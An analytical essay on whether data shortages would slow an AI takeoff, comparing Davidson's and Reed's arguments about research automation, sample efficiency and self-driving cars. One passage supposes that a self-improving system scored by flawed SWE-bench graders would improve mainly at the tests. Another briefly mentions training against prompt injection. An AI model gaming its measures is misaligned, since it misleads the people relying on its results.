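The modern version of the dispute is about whether a shortage of data would prevent a fast takeoff. Tom Davidson, the sole author of Forethought's September 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, thinks it would slow one down without stopping it. He splits the future into three phases. AI first comes to match people at AI research, mainly through continued scaling. A software intelligence explosion follows, and AI then learns the rest of the economy's jobs. The table gives his view of how each type of data shortage affects each phase:

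| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Already limits the gains from pretraining | Developers may have to make data for many separate research skills |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a serious problem | Harder to improve above the level of the best people | Little human writing about newly invented techniques |
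| All other work | Small amounts are enough | No separate problem | Missing for most jobs at first, but quick to collect |

Davidson accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, so he is optimistic only about what happens after AI has matched human researchers. At that point, a company would progress as fast with only its AI systems as with only its human staff. He guesses that people and AI together would then supply about ten times as much research labor, making software progress roughly three times as fast.

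He isn't worried about quantity in the second phase because software progress means getting the same results from less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Quality and coverage are more of a problem.

### The human-quality ceiling and the paradigm tax

Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from experts or from things experts have built. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as demonstrations. Above the ceiling, an AI system has to use scarce computing power to work out demonstrations better than any it has seen.

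AlphaGo Zero did something similar when its search found better moves than its network suggested. But its search could use the rules of Go to work out where each line of play led, and longer thinking is less reliable when nothing outside the model corrects it. Davidson still expects a modest slowdown, for two reasons. Experts already build environments they can check but couldn't solve themselves, and data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, which may not have slowed progress.

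Davidson calls the second obstacle the "paradigm tax". A language model learns to understand the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, answers and programs that use the idea in different settings, not from the paper that introduced it. If an AI system invents a replacement, none of that material will exist, and a few write-ups won't be enough because a model needs vastly more text than a person does to learn an idea. The system could fall back below human level at research because its own discovery had made its training data outdated. A developer can deal with the problem by generating a large and varied body of examples or by improving how models learn, or avoid it by passing up promising techniques, but all of these slow progress.

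In board games, new moves are no harder to test than familiar ones. When AlphaGo Zero dropped the professionals' corner sequences in favor of its own variations, self-play still tested them under the same rules and produced as many examples as it needed.

Davidson is not entirely consistent about how long a lack of writing about new paradigms would delay progress. In his summary, he says every new paradigm has this problem, so every step takes longer. Later, he says the problem disappears once models can learn a new idea from a few examples. He expects progress to accelerate in either case.

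A reader raised a harder problem in a comment under Forethought's newsletter version. Research taste has to keep up as the field changes, which requires learning from little data, so perhaps acceleration can't begin until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Davidson's footnotes contain a partial answer. People could keep doing the parts of research for which data is scarcest, and when a technique is new, no human has years of experience with it either. Thousands of copies of a model could read everything about it and practise in parallel. That would work well where practice produces a clear score, but practising research taste mostly doesn't produce one.

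### When a handicap stops acceleration

Davidson's conclusion depends on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat superhuman, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If a data shortage makes each step take 1.5 times as long, the first takes six months and the second takes one and a half. Progress is slower, but the second step is still much shorter than the first.

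This works because the handicap is the same at both steps. The next table starts from steps of 12, 8 and 5.33 months, each two-thirds as long as the one before, and multiplies them by different handicaps:

| Handicap at each step | Step 1 (months) | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 8 | 5.33 |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 18 | 12 | 8 |
| 1.5, 1.8, 2.16 | 18 | 14.4 | 11.5 |
| 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
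| 1.5, 3, 6 | 18 | 24 | 32 |

With a constant handicap, progress accelerates at the same rate as it does without one. If the handicap grows by half at each step, it cancels the acceleration, and if it grows faster, progress slows down. An endless series of steps would take 36 months in total with no handicap and 54 with a constant one, but in the fourth row the total has no limit.

Davidson gives an argument for a constant handicap. Once AI is above the ceiling, no step can draw on a stock of human expertise, so the lack of one shouldn't hurt later steps more than earlier ones. He also considers that data may get gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. Past progress would then already include some of the slowdown, and passing the ceiling might even remove it.

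But both versions assume that data doesn't keep getting harder to make above the ceiling, and it might. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. According to *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years*, developers lack suitable data for projects that last months, and such projects would matter more as AI took over larger pieces of research. R-Zero's labels also became less accurate as its questions got harder, but that was a small model marking its own work, so it is only weak evidence about an AI company with thousands of automated researchers.

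One recent development could limit the handicap. James Tillman, writing in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, describes models that keep improving when they spend far more computing on a task than they did in training. AlphaGo Zero could do this with more simulations per move than it had used in training. Early reasoning models apparently couldn't, and Tillman thinks AI companies began to master it only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. If it works widely, a developer could train a model on tasks that need little computing and use it on tasks that need much more. He warns that this differs from training on short tasks and succeeding at long ones, because a model can also use extra computing to do better at a short task.

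All of this assumes that the steps would get shorter without a data problem, which is disputed. A standard model uses a number *r*, roughly how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* includes an estimate in which limited computing power cuts *r* by about a factor of three, to below 1. It also proposes experiments to measure how much past software progress came from better data. Davidson thinks data quality may account for a large share of the efficiency gains that forecasters extrapolate. If it does, part of the past trend came from human experts.

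### Scarce expertise in AI research

Tom Reed's essay is mainly about other kinds of work, but he told Transformer that the need for data would also slow the automation of AI research. Research involves coordinating many projects, running huge computing clusters and producing chips, and much of what people know about these is unwritten. He expects that even if everyone at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the recordings would take months and the first attempt to use them would fail. He expects such delays to stretch a takeoff by several years. The chip example doesn't count against a *software* intelligence explosion, which by definition needs no growth in hardware, but the examples of coordinating projects and running clusters do.

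Companies that build environments already see some of this. Peter McIntyre's company Trajectory Labs trains models against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI system. It needs expert attackers to write the tasks, and the supply of them is limited. He told Transformer that trying to go too fast would "just produce slop", but he is describing today's methods and allows that this could change. His account is good evidence of delay in Davidson's first phase, where Davidson already expects some. It is evidence of delay in the second phase only if human experts would still be scarce and necessary after AI had matched them at research, and it seems likely that such a system could also attack software. Davidson replies that money will solve the problem and "the market economy will find a way", since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

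### Does the learning algorithm transfer to other work?

The third phase needs a different argument, because an AI system trained to do AI research would have had little practice at law or factory management. Davidson argues that learning algorithms transfer well even though trained networks don't, as AlphaZero showed with board games. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. If automated researchers discovered an algorithm that learned as efficiently as people do, he expects it would work for most jobs.

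AlphaZero only partly supports the case for a fast takeoff. Its algorithm transferred from Go to chess and shogi, but DeepMind supplied a complete training environment for each game in the form of an exact simulator. The transfer shows that people didn't have to redesign the learner for each game, but it doesn't show how the same learner would perform in a field with no simulator and no final score.

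Human learning is the better example because people learn jobs that nobody can simulate, but they learn them at work, from colleagues, customers and their own mistakes. Davidson expects AI to go through this stage too, but quickly. He suggests developing a learning method on some digital tasks, then testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or specialized accounting software, and on a few real jobs. These tests would at least measure how well the method transfers.

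He also thinks the necessary recordings would be easy to make. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in every job. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

Companies might refuse to share what they know. Davidson gives an example in which three companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now owns something scarce and takes $4 of the $5. Two companies therefore lose money if they sell without the third, and if the other two are willing to sell, a company offered $3 or less would make more by holding out. Davidson expects companies to get around this with exclusive deals,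 in which the AI trained on a company's data works only for that company, although the AI would then learn more slowly than if companies pooled their data.

### Reed's case for real problems

In his May 2026 essay, Reed argues that this third phase would be slow. Systems get good at what they practise, he says, and practice needs a supply of real problems. He cites Mechanize's description of its work, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes one observed failure. If reinforcement learning generalized widely, AI companies wouldn't need to spend a week fixing each failure separately.

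Reed thinks simulated problems aren't enough, partly because an isolated system can't tell whether it is really improving. On the software test SWE-bench, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. A system that improved itself against such tests would seem to be approaching superintelligence while getting better mainly at the tests. The "Goodhart" in his title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

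Reed's other objection to simulation, which he calls more speculative, is about markets. Whether a product is good depends on what millions of people choose when they can buy it. Those choices don't exist before the product does, so no simulator can contain them, however intelligent it is. Reed credits the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek and illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each game, but within about five minutes his plans no longer match what the other players do.

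The Diplomacy experiments support a similar point, because DORA couldn't learn people's habits from self-play. They show that a learner needs some information from the people it will deal with, but not that collecting enough of it must take years.

### How little real data could be enough?

The obvious objection to Reed is that a more *sample-efficient* learner, one that needs less data to pick up a skill, could be deployed knowing little about a job and learn it almost at once. People can learn from little data, so such learning is possible. Reed gives two answers to this objection.

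He first says that even a thousandfold gain in efficiency doesn't help when the relevant data doesn't exist. This is a good argument that AI must enter the real economy before it masters it. But a new employee also starts with no data about the company's customers and collects it in the first few weeks. Davidson and Reed both accept that some real-world contact is necessary, so their disagreement here is about how long it would take.

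In a second answer, Reed questions whether researchers could develop the efficient learner in an isolated data center. They can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better at picking up new jobs without a varied set of real problems to compare them on, which evolution had but the data center would lack. Davidson's plan to test algorithms across very different digital tasks responds directly to this problem, but nobody knows whether digital tasks vary enough.

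There is also little record of gains in sample efficiency to extrapolate from. Reed attributes most past gains in AI efficiency to better data, and even Davidson says it is unclear how much more sample-efficient the training of language models has become. Bigger models won't close the gap with people either. Patel calculates from published scaling laws that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed to reach the same loss only about tenfold, while he estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than models. Fast automation of other work therefore depends on a new kind of learning algorithm, which AI systems that learn inefficiently would have to help discover.

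### Self-driving cars

Driving is the usual example of slow real-world learning. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the limits of AI, point out that self-driving cars followed a path similar to AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety limits how quickly each version can learn from the last. They told Prospect that rare situations, such as a box falling off a truck, are another reason for the delay. In his slides on AI adoption, Narayanan generalizes that adoption limits the speed of innovation when AI has to learn by doing.

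Patel compares how efficiently people and AI systems learn to drive. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, while Waymo and Tesla have needed vastly more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* objects that the teenager already has years of experience of the physical world and is only adapting it to cars. Patel allows for this and says that even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life, the companies used at least a thousand times as much data.

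Self-play can produce fairly good simulated drivers. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), agents trained without human demonstrations scored 0.31 with 10 maps and 0.91 with 50,000. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data raised the score from 0.31 to 0.43 with 10 maps, and from 0.60 to 0.72 with 100. Three hours of data helped less than thirty minutes. A little human data was useful when there were few maps, but training on more maps raised the score much further.

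The remaining errors are hard to eliminate. The agent's at-fault collision rate fell from 46 percent with 10 maps to 4 percent with 10,000, then stayed at about that level with 50,000. *SimScale* (2025) lists the accuracy of simulation among the limits on self-play for driving. Practice also isn't guaranteed to produce good driving because, as *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes, most of self-play's successes are in zero-sum games, while driving involves many road users whose interests partly coincide.

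The same paper gives a human benchmark of one police-reported crash per 800,000 kilometers in the United States. To be 95 percent confident that its cars beat that rate, a company would need to drive them about 2.4 million kilometers without a crash. A hundred cars covering 500 kilometers a day each would take 48 days, and a major software change could mean starting again. Testing on this scale wouldn't take decades, but it would be too slow to match AlphaZero's pace, and a better learning algorithm wouldn't shorten it.

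Medicine and heavy industry have the same problem as self-driving cars, since mistakes there can also kill people. In AI research, a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power, so the history of self-driving cars is much better evidence about Davidson's third phase than about his second.
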